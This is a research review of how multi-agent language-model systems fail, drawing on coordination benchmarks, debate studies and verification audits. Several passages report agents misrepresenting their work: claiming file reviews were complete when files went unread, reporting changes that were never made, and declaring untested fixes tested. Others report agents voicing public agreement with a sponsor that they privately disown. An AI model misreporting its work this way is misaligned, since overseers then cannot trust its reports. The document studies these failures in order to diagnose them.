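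Across 750 runs with ten models, this agent's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8% of turns without the added pressure and in 39.9% with it. When the added background strengthened the agent's own position instead, they differed in only 0.5% of turns, so extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. One agent backed a promotion in public, then said off the record that the evidence for it was insufficient and that it had backed the promotion partly to "honor my sponsor's influence." The rate varied widely between models. When the pressure came from a past relationship, it was 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

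In Huang's chats, agents often kept quiet about a claim that they accepted in private, while in the debates they voiced agreement that they took back in private. Public messages can therefore show too little agreement or too much, so a reader can't apply the same correction to all of them. The agents' prompts are a better guide because they describe the favour or the need for support, and anyone with the complete trace can read them. Agreement with a sponsor is less reliable evidence of what an agent believes than agreement with a stranger, and silence after a claim that others keep repeating is weak evidence that an agent rejects it.

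### Whether a private answer shows a belief

A private answer is also an output, and the wording of the question can shape it. Huang's original question told agents to draw on their knowledge and on what the group had discussed, so a false answer might only have summarised that discussion. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the agents' inputs from saved records and asked again, this time for the answer each agent itself believed was correct.

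When the researchers re-asked a sample of agents, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false and 9.1% became true. The share of agents giving the false answer fell from 58.8% at the end to 53.1% on re-asking. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that agents were merely staying consistent with what they had said. Agents could also report the group's view separately from their own. Of those that named the false answer as the group's conclusion, 13.7% gave the true one as their own.

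This is good evidence that most of the false answers were more than summaries, but it doesn't measure belief directly. The same model still answered the new question with the same recent discussion in its input, and rewording the question alone cut the Gemma model's share of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8%. Huang and colleagues use "private belief" to mean the answer an agent gives from its current context. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues state that their off-the-record replies give no privileged access to belief. A promise of confidentiality may lead the model to write the reservations that people would expect someone in that role to have.

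Neither study asked the agents to act on their answers, which would have been a more demanding test. Suppose Grace had to enter the painter's birthplace in a database. If agents entered the same place they had named privately, whether Orchies or Amsterdam, the private answer would predict an action and so be much better evidence of a belief that guides what the agent does.

Few ordinary traces contain private answers, but an analyst who has the complete inputs can collect them by questioning the model after the run. Huang and colleagues rebuilt 8,840 of their questions from the saved records, and every one matched the original exactly. Questions asked after the run can't disturb it, but the analyst needs access to the same version of the model.

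### Labelling beliefs and tracking common ground

Without private answers, someone has to label beliefs from the dialogue. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) measured how well language models do this on recordings of human pairs. One person, the searcher, moved through a building looking for coloured boxes. The other, the director, had an incomplete map and gave instructions over an audio link. After each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, annotators recorded what both people believed, what they wanted to achieve and what they had agreed to do.

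Three language models and two people worked from the words alone. To produce a reference version, two people also annotated the dialogues with video from the searcher's headcam and a view of the director's map. Language models then compared the versions and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

- In a belief contradiction, the two speakers hold opposing beliefs about the same thing, such as which room contains the green box.
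- An omission leaves out an update that the reference version contains.
- An unsupported belief is one that the reference version neither confirms nor rules out.
- A false belief is wrong according to the reference version without directly contradicting it.

Added up over the six dialogues, the counts were:

| Annotator | Belief contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
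|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

The comparison, in which the people seem to do worse than two of the models, is unfair to them because each model judged its own annotations, while Claude judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the flagged discrepancies in the first dialogue by hand and confirmed 98 of 187 in the people's annotations, 155 of 177 in o3-mini's, 147 of 186 in Gemma's and 383 of 528 in Claude's. The people therefore had the fewest confirmed errors, although the check could not reveal errors that the judges had missed.

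All these models are well behind the best available, so the totals are weak evidence about current ones. The error types are still useful to anyone who checks a belief table. Unsupported beliefs deserve particular attention, because the models added many more of them than the people did. If an annotator fills every cell with something plausible, the table looks complete but leads the reader to investigate beliefs that no agent showed any sign of holding.

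Belief contradictions need different treatment because, as Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define them, they could include a real disagreement between the two speakers, which an accurate table should preserve. The relevant concept is common ground, the set of propositions that both speakers accept and take each other to accept. Analysts track it by updating each speaker's beliefs separately after every turn and then comparing them.

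Suppose the searcher reports a green box in "this room", meaning room 3. The director, who thinks the searcher is in room 2, replies "got it" and marks room 2 on the map. Their common ground now includes the green box but not its location. Both think they agree on the location, so each is mistaken about what the other knows. If the annotator kept only one shared list, it would include "green box found" but would not show the misunderstanding. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point to related work on dialogues between people with unequal access to their surroundings, where annotators record each speaker's perspective for this reason.

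The same procedure works on messages between agents. A complete trace also records what each agent received, whereas the annotators without video could not know what the searcher had seen but never mentioned. Deciding when to move a proposition into the common ground is hard even for trained readers, and *The Collaboration Tax* reported low agreement on grounding. A reply of "Got it" is weak evidence that an agent understood a message. A later step that uses the information correctly, such as logging in with the phone number as username, is much stronger evidence.

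## Locating the point where coordination broke

A belief table can show that an agent received information and then acted against it, but it doesn't settle whether the agents coordinated badly or one of them did its own part badly. These failures need different repairs. Better messages won't help an agent that can't write the code, and a more capable agent may still write half a program that doesn't fit the other half.

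*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two programming agents were adding types to the same file in separate workspaces. Agent A, which was adding a type called guid, told agent B that its own pattern for matching guids included curly braces, and warned that the two versions would conflict if B added the type as well. B replied that it would add the complete section, including the guid type. The merged program kept B's pattern, which had no braces, and the guid tests failed.

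A reader needs three kinds of evidence to work this out:

- The messages show that B knew about the braces and planned to duplicate A's work. They don't show whether that did any harm.
- The code that B wrote contains a wrong pattern, which on its own looks like ordinary bad work.
- The merged program fails the guid tests. Since guid was A's feature, a reader who had only this result would probably blame A.

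Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) presents the exchange as B disregarding a warning, but B may have tried to act on it. Git, the version-control software that merged the two versions, doesn't report a conflict when both sides make exactly the same change, so B may have copied A's type to avoid one. If so, the failure was partly a copying error, because B got the pattern wrong.

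For mixed cases like this, Khatua and colleagues let a reader label a run a coordination failure only if the conversation contains explicit evidence of one. If the only evidence is in the code or the error message, the reader attributes the failure to one agent's work. This rule stops readers from explaining every bug as a misunderstanding, but it could miss cases where agents should have talked and didn't. The researchers apply it loosely in one of their own examples, counting a run as a coordination failure even though the two agents sent no messages and the merged program crashed because two files imported each other.

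Readers who have the code can also test each agent's part separately. If both parts pass their own tests but the merged program fails, the problem is in how the parts fit together. If one part fails by itself, the more likely cause is a mistake in that agent's own work, unless the agents had agreed that this part would rely on the other agent's code.

### Two agents, two features and one repository

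CooperBench has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each receives a description of one feature to add. They work in separate containers but can message each other at any time. Each message appears in the recipient's input at the recipient's next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. The harness then merges their changes and runs both features' tests on the result.

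The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the two features in each task can coexist. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents usually need to coordinate.

To measure how much splitting the work lowers the success rate, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent. GPT-5 solved 315 tasks (48%) alone and 183 (28%) as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 307 (47%) alone and 168 (26%) as a pair. Since the same models could often write both features alone, a lack of programming skill can't explain most of the gap.

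On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would happen anyway if each extra agent added another feature that could fail. If those features failed independently, the 68.6% rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, so the observed drop is steeper than we would expect from the added work alone.

The gap between agents working alone and in teams has narrowed with newer models. CooperBench (2026), the project's results page, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 passed 56% of the tasks alone and 51% as two peers who shared a Git repository. A team with a shared task list, a scratchpad (a common file for notes) and a lead agent that merged both parts passed 61%. In a smaller test, passes fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46 without the scratchpad, which suggests that shared notes helped. Whether a team helps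 may also depend on the task. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that enforces separate roles, found that teams help where single agents struggle and hurt where single agents already do well.

The May results page concludes that agents now fail at integration rather than at writing the features. In 72% of the peers' failures and 87% of the structured team's, no tests ran because the merged code didn't apply or couldn't load. These figures suggest an integration problem, but one agent's faulty import would also stop every test from running, and the page gives no comparable figure for agents that worked alone.

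It also reports that 32% of the peer pairs submitted identical code, and treats this as a failure in which both agents copy one feature and lose the other. But identical code passes if it contains both features, so a reader would have to check each case to tell which ones failed.

### Failures that came from the task

Some pairs of agents failed because the task was flawed, not because they worked or coordinated badly. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited CooperBench in *Relic* and judged that 183 of the 652 tasks have tests that the task descriptions don't support. One description calls a parameter "compress" while the test uses "compression". Another test accepts only the exact error text "Editing failed", which the agents had no way to know. One pair of features requires opposite behaviour when a program saves a file.

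The published totals imply that on these 183 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 51 alone, 52 as two peers and 54 as a team with a lead. How the agents were organised made almost no difference there, so a reader looking for the moment when coordination broke would often have had nothing to find. On the other 469 tasks the differences are larger than in the full set, with pass rates of 59.1% for the peers, 66.3% for one agent and 74.4% for the team.

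Du and colleagues' system, Relic, passed 79.1% of the 469 tasks. In Relic, two peers with no lead agent propose working rules, and the software enforces the ones they adopt. This result used Claude Opus 4.6, while the others used GPT-5.5. On 47 tasks where every arrangement used Opus 4.6, ordinary peers solved 13, one agent solved 26 and Relic solved 28. Two agents therefore need not do much worse than one, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that they do better.

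The audit should be read with some caution because Du and colleagues ran it alongside an evaluation of their own system. Before they removed any tasks, Relic and the team with a lead were tied at about 63%.

### Symptoms and causes in the failed pairs

Khatua and colleagues began with symptoms that a reader can observe, and defined them much as the Berkeley researchers did for MAST. GPT-5 then gave every failed run from five models a main symptom. The six most common were:

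| Symptom | What the reader sees | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents build the same thing, and one version overwrites the other | 33.2% |
| Divergent architecture | The agents make incompatible design decisions, even if the merge reports no conflict | 29.7% |
| Repetition | Status messages repeat what the partner already knows | 14.7% |
| Unresponsiveness | A direct question gets no answer | 8.7% |
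| Unverifiable claims | An agent reports a change that its partner can't check | 4.3% |
| Broken commitment | An agent says that a change is complete, but the change is absent | 3.7% |

The remaining 5.6% involved narrower problems, such as an agent relying on an interface that its partner had renamed. Human experts labelled 50 runs independently and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. Because no single symptom dominates, chance agreement would be only about 23%, so 48 out of 50 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.95.

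A reliable label may still not explain a failure well. Repetition is the main symptom in about one in seven failed runs, but a repeated status message cannot break a program, and at most uses up steps or crowds out something more useful.

The researchers read 50 failed traces by hand and sorted the causes into failures of expectation (42%), commitment (32%) and communication (26%). These are 21, 16 and 13 traces, too few to be sure of the ranking. The paper gives an agreement figure for the symptoms but none for the causes, and its examples show that identifying the causes takes a lot of interpretation.

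In an **expectation** failure, one agent says clearly what it is doing, and the other proceeds as if that work weren't happening. In one example, agents A and B were both changing `prompts.py` in the Outlines library. A said its new function would call B's `get_global_filters()`. B said it would insert a `GLOBAL_FILTERS` block with functions to register and unregister filters. The combined program still failed. Khatua and colleagues explain that A heard B's plan but went ahead as if B's code wouldn't exist.

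The quoted messages also fit a different explanation. A does refer to B's code, but names a function that B's message doesn't mention. Checking B's code would show whether B wrote a function with that name. If B didn't, the agents had failed to agree on an interface, and the case would be closer to a communication failure.

In a **commitment** failure, an agent promises to do something and doesn't do it. One agent wrote that it would add a "bypass check" at lines 100–104 and later reported, with a tick, that it had finished, but the merged program contained no bypass code. Its partner couldn't have caught this because it had no access to the first agent's workspace.

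Before calling it a broken promise, a reader should look at the agent's code from before the merge. If the check is missing there, the agent never wrote it; if it is present, the merge lost it. In another run, a merge lost work this way when one agent added functions to a file while its partner rewrote a class in the same region. Git reported no conflicts, but the merged file was missing the functions.

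**Communication.** The agents never establish the shared information they need. In one case, an agent found a conflict and asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never replied, and both carried on with assumptions that may not have matched. The reader should check whether the partner had already finished when the question was sent. If so, it had no next step at which the question could appear, and the fault may lie in asking too late or in a harness that let the partner stop.

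The way agents are connected can also rule out some explanations. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was building a file-transfer tool and posted all its messages to a shared pool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated square function, and those tests passed the next review. The tester had access to the reviewer's request, so it wasn't lost on the way, as it could have been in a chain where each agent hears only from the one before it.

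Liu and colleagues found that failure modes in 851 traces from the MAST collection varied with how the agents were arranged. Agents in chains more often withheld or ignored information, and agents in shared pools more often departed from the original task. Each system in that collection has its own arrangement, so other differences between the systems could be responsible. But the researchers report broadly similar patterns in 408 further traces, for which they built all four arrangements with the same software.

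### Agreeing on lines but not on behaviour

Agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts, but about as many pairs succeeded without the messaging tool.

Part of the explanation lies in how the harness merges code. It first tries an ordinary Git merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they clash, and then calls a small model trained to clear up trivial conflicts. The success rates before and after these extra attempts were:

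| Model | Messages allowed? | Ordinary merge only | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 20.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 16.7% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, messages between agents helped both models. Extra merge attempts removed that advantage, because simple software could repair many of the problems the agents had avoided by talking. In a project without such software, the messages would have helped more than the headline result suggests.

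The messages and the merging software could not make up for a disagreement about what the code should do. One pair of agents was extending a function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages, that groups items by an attribute such as city. Agent 1 was adding a case_sensitive option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities and was supposed to be off by default. Agent 2 was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both had to change the same line, which lists the function's options.

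The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 put both options into its own version, then incorrectly reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Agent 1 had the correct value but didn't object when it received the report. Khatua and colleagues argue that one message stating the right default would have prevented the failure. They show agent 2's report but not the matching line of its code, so it's unclear whether the code also had the wrong value.

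The instructions probably contributed as well. The prompt required agents to prevent any merge conflicts and included several requests for exact line ranges. It also instructed them to share their approach early, but it had no instruction to agree on defaults or the behaviour of shared functions. The agents mostly coordinated on what the prompt covered. The researchers say that better prompts brought only marginal gains, but most of the changes they describe were meant to prevent conflicts, so this result doesn't show what a prompt about behaviour would have achieved.

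Khatua and colleagues noticed more specific agreements in the successful runs. Some agents named the exact lines they would leave alone, and one offered its partner two complete ways to divide the work. The paper reports that such agreements were largely absent from the failed runs but gives no counts for either group. The Jinja pair also had a precise agreement about lines and still failed. A behaviour helps to explain failure only if it is less common in successful runs, so an analyst has to label the traces from both groups.

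### Evidence cards from 3,211 failed debates

Pitre and colleagues coded both groups in their debate study. In most tasks, a debate lasted at most five rounds. If the agents still disagreed, a moderator usually chose the final answer. The researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

A language model first condensed each trace into an evidence card. The card records how each agent's answers changed, what went wrong from one round to the next, and the pattern over the whole debate, and it identifies the round and agents responsible for each item. The model then proposed three to eight short tags per card, each with evidence and a justification. For example, if a card showed that one of three agents had the right date in round 1 but switched in round 2 to the wrong date the other two had given, a suitable tag would be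 "correct minority abandoned".

The researchers chose six broad categories before they began: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A model sorted the tags into these categories. The researchers then grouped the tags that didn't fit by similarity, and another model looked for new labels among the groups. The finished taxonomy has 26 specific labels, and three of the most common are subdivided. This method is less open than the one behind MAST because only the detail came from the traces.

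The most common label was persistent wrong framing, which applied to 62.1% of the failures. In these cases, agents keep using a flawed interpretation even after someone offers a correction or an alternative. Premature consensus was second, at 59.6%, and means that agents settle on an answer without checking it independently.

Pitre and colleagues tested the codebook's coverage on 200 failed debates and also compared the automatic labels with the final human ones. The F1 score was 0.84 for specific labels and 0.91 for broad categories. F1 combines the share of automatic labels that were right with the share of human labels that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. The agreement is good, but both the people and the model knew that every debate had failed.

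### How errors change from round to round

Most errors in round 1 were individual mistakes of reasoning or framing. Errors peaked in round 2, when agents first saw one another's answers, and a larger share of them concerned consensus. Later rounds had fewer new errors, and more of those were failures to recover.

Some of this pattern follows from how the debates are set up. Agents can't copy one another before they have seen one another's answers, and they can't fail to recover from a mistake before one has been made. Debates also stop once the agents agree, so fewer of them reach the later rounds. The peak in round 2 is still a useful guide for a reader with limited time, because an individual mistake can first become the group's answer in that round.

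Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed recovery matters more than isolated mistakes in the first round. Their own figures for the six datasets without programming tasks complicate this:

| First majority | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |

About 92% of the debates that ended with a wrong answer had started with a wrong majority, and discussion rarely overturned a correct majority. In 13.5% of all debates, a minority started with the right answer but the group still ended up wrong. In another 3.6%, the group abandoned a correct majority answer. Together, these cases make up at most about 39% of the failures. In the rest, no agent started with the correct answer, so bad individual work describes the failure at least as well as bad coordination does.

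The effects of design changes support the same conclusion. When agents could retrieve relevant documents, the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning roles, adding a hierarchy or going from three agents to seven made no clear difference. So when a trace shows a group that never recovered, the group may mostly have lacked information.

Larger groups handled correct minorities worse. With three agents, a correct minority overturned a wrong majority in 7.9% of cases and lost to it in 11.4%. With seven, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one agent with the right answer. That could explain the rise in losses, but not the drop in wins.

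### What 500 successful debates add

Since 91.2% of the 500 successful debates contained an error too, the useful comparison is how often each kind of error occurs in the two groups. The failure figures below are weighted so that both groups have the same mix of datasets:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
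| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appeared in a third of the failed debates and just as often in the successful ones, which undermines the case for making the agents reason better. A developer who studied only the failures would have had a quotation to back up each error and could reasonably have chosen that fix.

If half of all debates fail, a debate with a reasoning error has a 50% chance of having failed, the same as any other debate. For a debate with persistent wrong framing, the chance is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08), or about 88%.

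As with failures to recover, part of that difference comes from the definition, because a group that keeps a flawed interpretation to the end will usually give a wrong answer.

The model also received different prompts for the two groups of traces. For the failures, the prompt asked how each agent had contributed to the failure. For the successes, it asked for any errors that the trace supported and didn't reveal the outcome. Communication errors appeared more common in the successes (34.6%) than in the failures (18.4%), which the researchers attribute mostly to minor errors that only the second prompt picked up. They therefore interpret only the large gaps. The different prompts could also hide a real difference in reasoning errors, for which the two groups had equal figures.

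Even a large gap may disappear in a fairer comparison. To train a model to warn of errors early, Pitre and colleagues assembled 304 other debates in pairs, one correct and one incorrect on the same question. This time a language model labelled all of them, without access to the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. Failed recovery after disagreement was also split almost evenly once the researchers removed the final answer from its definition.

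These debates were a different mix, and the definition of premature consensus was stricter, so the results don't invalidate the gap between 20% and 71%. But they suggest hindsight and harder questions account for much of it. A reader who knows the answer was wrong can easily call the agreement premature. The paired debates had no label for persistent wrong framing, so it's unclear how much the same factors contribute to the gap between 8% and 60%. Finding out would require labeling both groups under the same instructions, with the outcomes hidden and the questions matched.

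## Why checking did not catch the error

When a run fails despite a code review, test or other check, a reader has to explain both how the error arose and why the check did not catch it.

Two of MAST's failure modes, "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification", are failures of the check itself. One maths team had to work out a forgotten quiz score from eight known scores and a mean of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine, answered 130, and didn't check the result. If any agent had put 130 back into the list, it would have found a mean of about 78 instead of 70.

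Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that ChatDev, the simulated software company, wrote and reviewed. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but its bugs made it unusable. No agent had compared the program's behaviour with the rules of chess.

A MetaGPT run on chess gives an example of weak tests. The code has movement rules for pawns, followed by the comment "Add more piece logic here". The tests place a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king on the board and require each to make one particular move. None of the five tests tries an illegal move, so a program that let any piece go anywhere would pass them all. If the board were set up for the start of a game, White's own pawns would also block four of the required moves, and a correct program would fail those tests.

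Many of the verifiers in the MAST traces were prompted to check thoroughly, but they mostly looked at whether the code compiled or still contained TODO comments.

To see whether a stronger check would help, Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that work continued until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. ChatDev then completed 13 of 32 programming tasks, up from 8. The paper reports this as a gain of 15.6%, meaning percentage points (from 25.0% to 40.6%), and the relative gain is about 63%.

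The paper's main text attributes the gain to a check against the task's overall goal, but the change also gave the agents more rounds to revise their work. Either could explain the gain, and so could luck, because at these success rates the difference between two sets of 32 attempts has a standard deviation of nearly four tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same change raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

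A trial with the AG2 maths team also gives little reason to think a separate verifier is always the best fix. The researchers gave a verifier agent the final say over a problem solver and a coder. Over six runs on the same 200 problems, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o and from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4, though the GPT-4 change was not significant. Keeping the original team and adding a verification section to its prompt gave higher accuracy with both models, at 89.0% with GPT-4o and 89.8% with GPT-4.

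Poor checks also occur in successful runs. A language model that wasn't told which runs had succeeded found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successes and 25% of its failures. These percentages suggest groups of only 10 and 20 runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A careless check does no harm when there is no error to catch, so a reader who finds one still has to show that it let a real error through.

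### Five questions about a failed check

A run by HyperAgent, a team of programming agents, shows how to examine a check step by step. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, where using a range slider stopped other controls from responding. A planner agent directed the work and an executor agent ran the tests. The table follows the account that Wang and colleagues give:

| Question | Where to look | In the Matplotlib run |
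|---|---|---|
| What was the verifier's task? | The request and the verifier's role prompt | To test the planner's change |
| What evidence did it have? | Its recorded inputs and the tools it could use | A test script that opened a plot window for someone to operate by hand |
| What did it inspect? | Its tool calls and their results | The script's only output, a message about fonts |
| What did it conclude? | Its report | The problem "has been resolved", but "The above output is just an example" |
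| What changed afterwards? | The next steps of the agents that received the report | The planner thanked the executor for the results, declared the solution tested and ended the run |

None of the agents operated the slider. The executor warned in its report that the output was only an example, but the planner kept the conclusion and dropped the warning. The patch might still have been correct, since the trace shows only that the agents hadn't tested it.

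MAST's labels for this run are disobeying a role specification and withholding information. Neither is a verification failure, so an analyst who searched the labels for failed checks would miss this run.

In another HyperAgent run, an editor agent reported that it had changed a function in Flask, a web framework. The executor ran a test, which failed because the function had not changed. The test exposed the false report because it ran the actual code, whereas the planner in the Matplotlib run had relied on another agent's description.

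### What the verifier inspected and what it reported

A verifier's account of its own work can also be wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service and checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job would have fit in the model's input. They counted a file as read if the agent's tool results contained even one line found only in that file.

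Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in 213 it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read at least part of every file. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

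A language model classified the agents' claims, but the counts of unread files came directly from the traces. These agents were reviewing documents and code, not other agents' runs, but a reader can compare any verifier's claims with its tool calls in the same way. If a verifier reports reviewing six files but its tool calls opened only four, the reader can tell which two it could not have checked.

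### Verdicts that no verifier gave

Sometimes the stored verdict comes from the harness rather than the verifier. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. If a model's reply was unreadable or the call to it failed, the harness recorded a rejection.

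In 10 of the 12 checks, Claude returned an error or a reply that the harness couldn't read, so no proof could have passed. The system required every reviewer to approve, and it didn't count a failed review as an approval. Each rule was sensible by itself, since a cautious system may well want all its reviewers to agree and a broken reviewer shouldn't let a proof through, but together they let one failed review block any proof. The runs finished normally and the result looked just like a unanimous rejection, so a reader could discover the problem only by opening the individual reviews.

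A check can find the right answer without changing the outcome, so the steps after it also need attention. In one MAST example, two agents had to calculate how long a painter would need for the last 7 rooms, at 7 hours each. One answered 14 hours and the other 49. The first agent reviewed the second's solution and gave 49 as the correct result, though it also reported a calculation error that didn't exist. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10, then kept 14 as its final answer.

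A review can even introduce confusion into later work. Xu and colleagues' system collected useful results from both proofs and reviews in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 results added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a reviewer's correction that a certain equation gives 4/9, not 5/8. It was meant to be read alongside the faulty argument, but in the library it looked like an established fact about the open problem. At least 21 of these 24 results later appeared in answers to the agents writing proofs, although Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether they did any harm.

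### How errors got past the checks in 95 failed runs

The study by Wang and colleagues that showed how often agents leave contrary evidence unused also followed each error from its origin to the final failure. Of its 95 failed runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a team of experts, and 7 from the MAST collection. The record for each run covers five things:

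- The origin is the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure.
- The spread is the path by which agents kept, repeated or acted on the error.
- The evidence is anything in the trace that contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and what the agents did with it.
- Detection means that an agent or a tool flagged something as wrong.
- The response is what the agents then did, such as retrying or changing the plan, and whether this removed the error.

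A separate instance of Claude read each trace in full and completed 38 fields, following four pages of instructions. It had to cite a step or line for each event, so anyone can check a particular record. The researchers revised the vocabulary after a pilot on 20 traces turned up 14 places where it didn't fit. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2. The study didn't compare Claude's readings with those of human readers, and the confidence ratings don't replace that comparison.

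Most errors entered early. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median error originated 18% of the way through, or about step 6 of a 33-step run. The median gap between the origin and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the error and reused it. Typically, a wrong belief entered one agent's plan or notes, passed to another agent in a message, and then guided an action.

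Only 9 of the 95 errors began during verification, while 34 began as agents carried out the work and 24 as they planned it. Verifiers in these runs therefore mostly failed to stop errors made elsewhere.

The traces often contained the evidence needed to catch the error. Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence in 68 runs, but agents acted on it in only 7. Pitre and colleagues found unused evidence much less often in their debates, where agents ignored or failed to share a relevant tool result or other evidence in 300 of 3,211 failures (about 9%). Their label was narrower, because Wang and colleagues also counted contradictory messages from other agents, and the tasks were different, so the rate in one system is a poor guide to the rate in another.

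An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The flag came from the agent that made the error or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in 3. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but no agent followed up.

Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, keeps a progress record that can show when the team is repeating itself. The orchestrator often detected the loop and changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so it returned in another form.

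The zero follows largely from the definition of an origin, so it is weaker evidence against checking than it seems. If agents had fully corrected an error in time, it wouldn't have contributed to the final failure, and the record would have started with a different error. The researchers did find several runs in which agents repaired one mistake and then failed because of another.

### What "incorrect verification" leaves unexplained

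Claude also gave the runs MAST labels, and 44 of the 95 received "incorrect verification". The errors behind those 44 runs were of five kinds, and each calls for a different check. The last column below builds on examples from Wang and colleagues:

| Kind of error at the origin | All failed runs | Runs labelled "incorrect verification" | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 16 | Make the decision again from the original evidence, without the worker's reasoning |
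| Fabricated fact or result | 25 | 16 | Look for the source or tool result behind the claim |
| Garbled handoff between agents | 8 | 6 | Compare the task under review with the user's original request |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 4 | Reopen the page, file or tool output |
| Defective brief | 4 | 2 | Question the instructions before accepting the result |

The remaining eight failures began with a tool or an outside system, and none of them received this label.

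A check that catches one kind of failure can miss another. In 12 of the 59 CaptainAgent runs, the failure began when the team received its task, mostly because the manager garbled the task or passed on a different one. A verifier that recalculated the answer from the manager's message could confirm a correct solution to the wrong problem. To catch the error, it would have needed the user's original request, which might not have been in its input.

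Fabrications led to this label more often than wrong decisions did (16 of 25 against 16 of 40). A made-up result may look more finished than a questionable plan. But the groups are small, and Wang and colleagues report that the kind of error is the hardest thing to label, so a human check could well change the counts.

The origin of an error also doesn't explain why the verifier missed it. Suppose two verifiers accept the same invented statistic. The first had a search tool and didn't use it, while the second saw only the worker's summary and couldn't look further. Both runs would have the same MAST label and the same kind of origin, but the fixes differ. The first verifier needs an instruction to look up sources, or a rule that blocks approval until it has, and the second needs access to the sources.

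### Which controls might have helped

Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls would have helped, and this part of the study is a judgement about the traces. For each run, Claude listed every control that would have seen the error and could have acted on it, then chose the most direct one. The leading results were:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
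|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A task contract, fixed at the start, with the goal and limits | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the files, pages or databases they describe | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |

Nobody reran the systems with any of these controls in place, and the paper itself calls the figures "not a measured intervention".

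The high count for independent judges deserves particular caution because Claude, itself a model, read the complete trace and knew that the run had failed. A judge working during the run wouldn't have known that. It might also have stopped good work, which this sample can't show because it contains no successful runs. A judge that rejected everything would have reached all 95 errors, and the verifier in *Viva La Vida* shows that a system can come close to rejecting everything by accident.

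In 26 runs, blocking one error might not have prevented the failure, because agents made a second, independent error that also contributed to it.

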